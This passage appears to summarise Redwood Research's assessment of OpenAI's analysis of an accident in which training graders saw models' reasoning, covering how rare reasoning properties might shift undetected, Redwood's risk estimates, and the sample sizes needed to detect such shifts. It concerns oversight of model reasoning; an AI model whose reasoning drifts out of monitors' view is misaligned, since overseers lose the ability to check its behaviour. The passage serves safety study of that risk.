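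Properties that OpenAI did not test, especially rare ones, may still respond at a different speed. In the one-number model, the same coefficient pushes the log-odds of a feature found in 0.1% of answers about 250 times less than those of a feature found in half of them. Rare properties therefore change more slowly, and experiments on common properties provide little evidence about them. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought its example of a rare effect was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

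Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. It says the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models that the mistake would otherwise have caused it, and it tentatively estimates a 3% chance of one kind of undetected effect. It adds that fine-tuning on earlier models' outputs, or rewards for final answers that also affect the reasoning, may well matter more than the accidental grading. A change in the reasoning alone would therefore not show that the graders caused it.

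Detecting a change in a rare behaviour is feasible if the developer knows what to count. Detecting a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% at two standard errors takes about 24,000 answers from each of two models, one trained with graders that had access to the reasoning and one trained without that access. Attributing the fall to the graders would still require repeated training runs.
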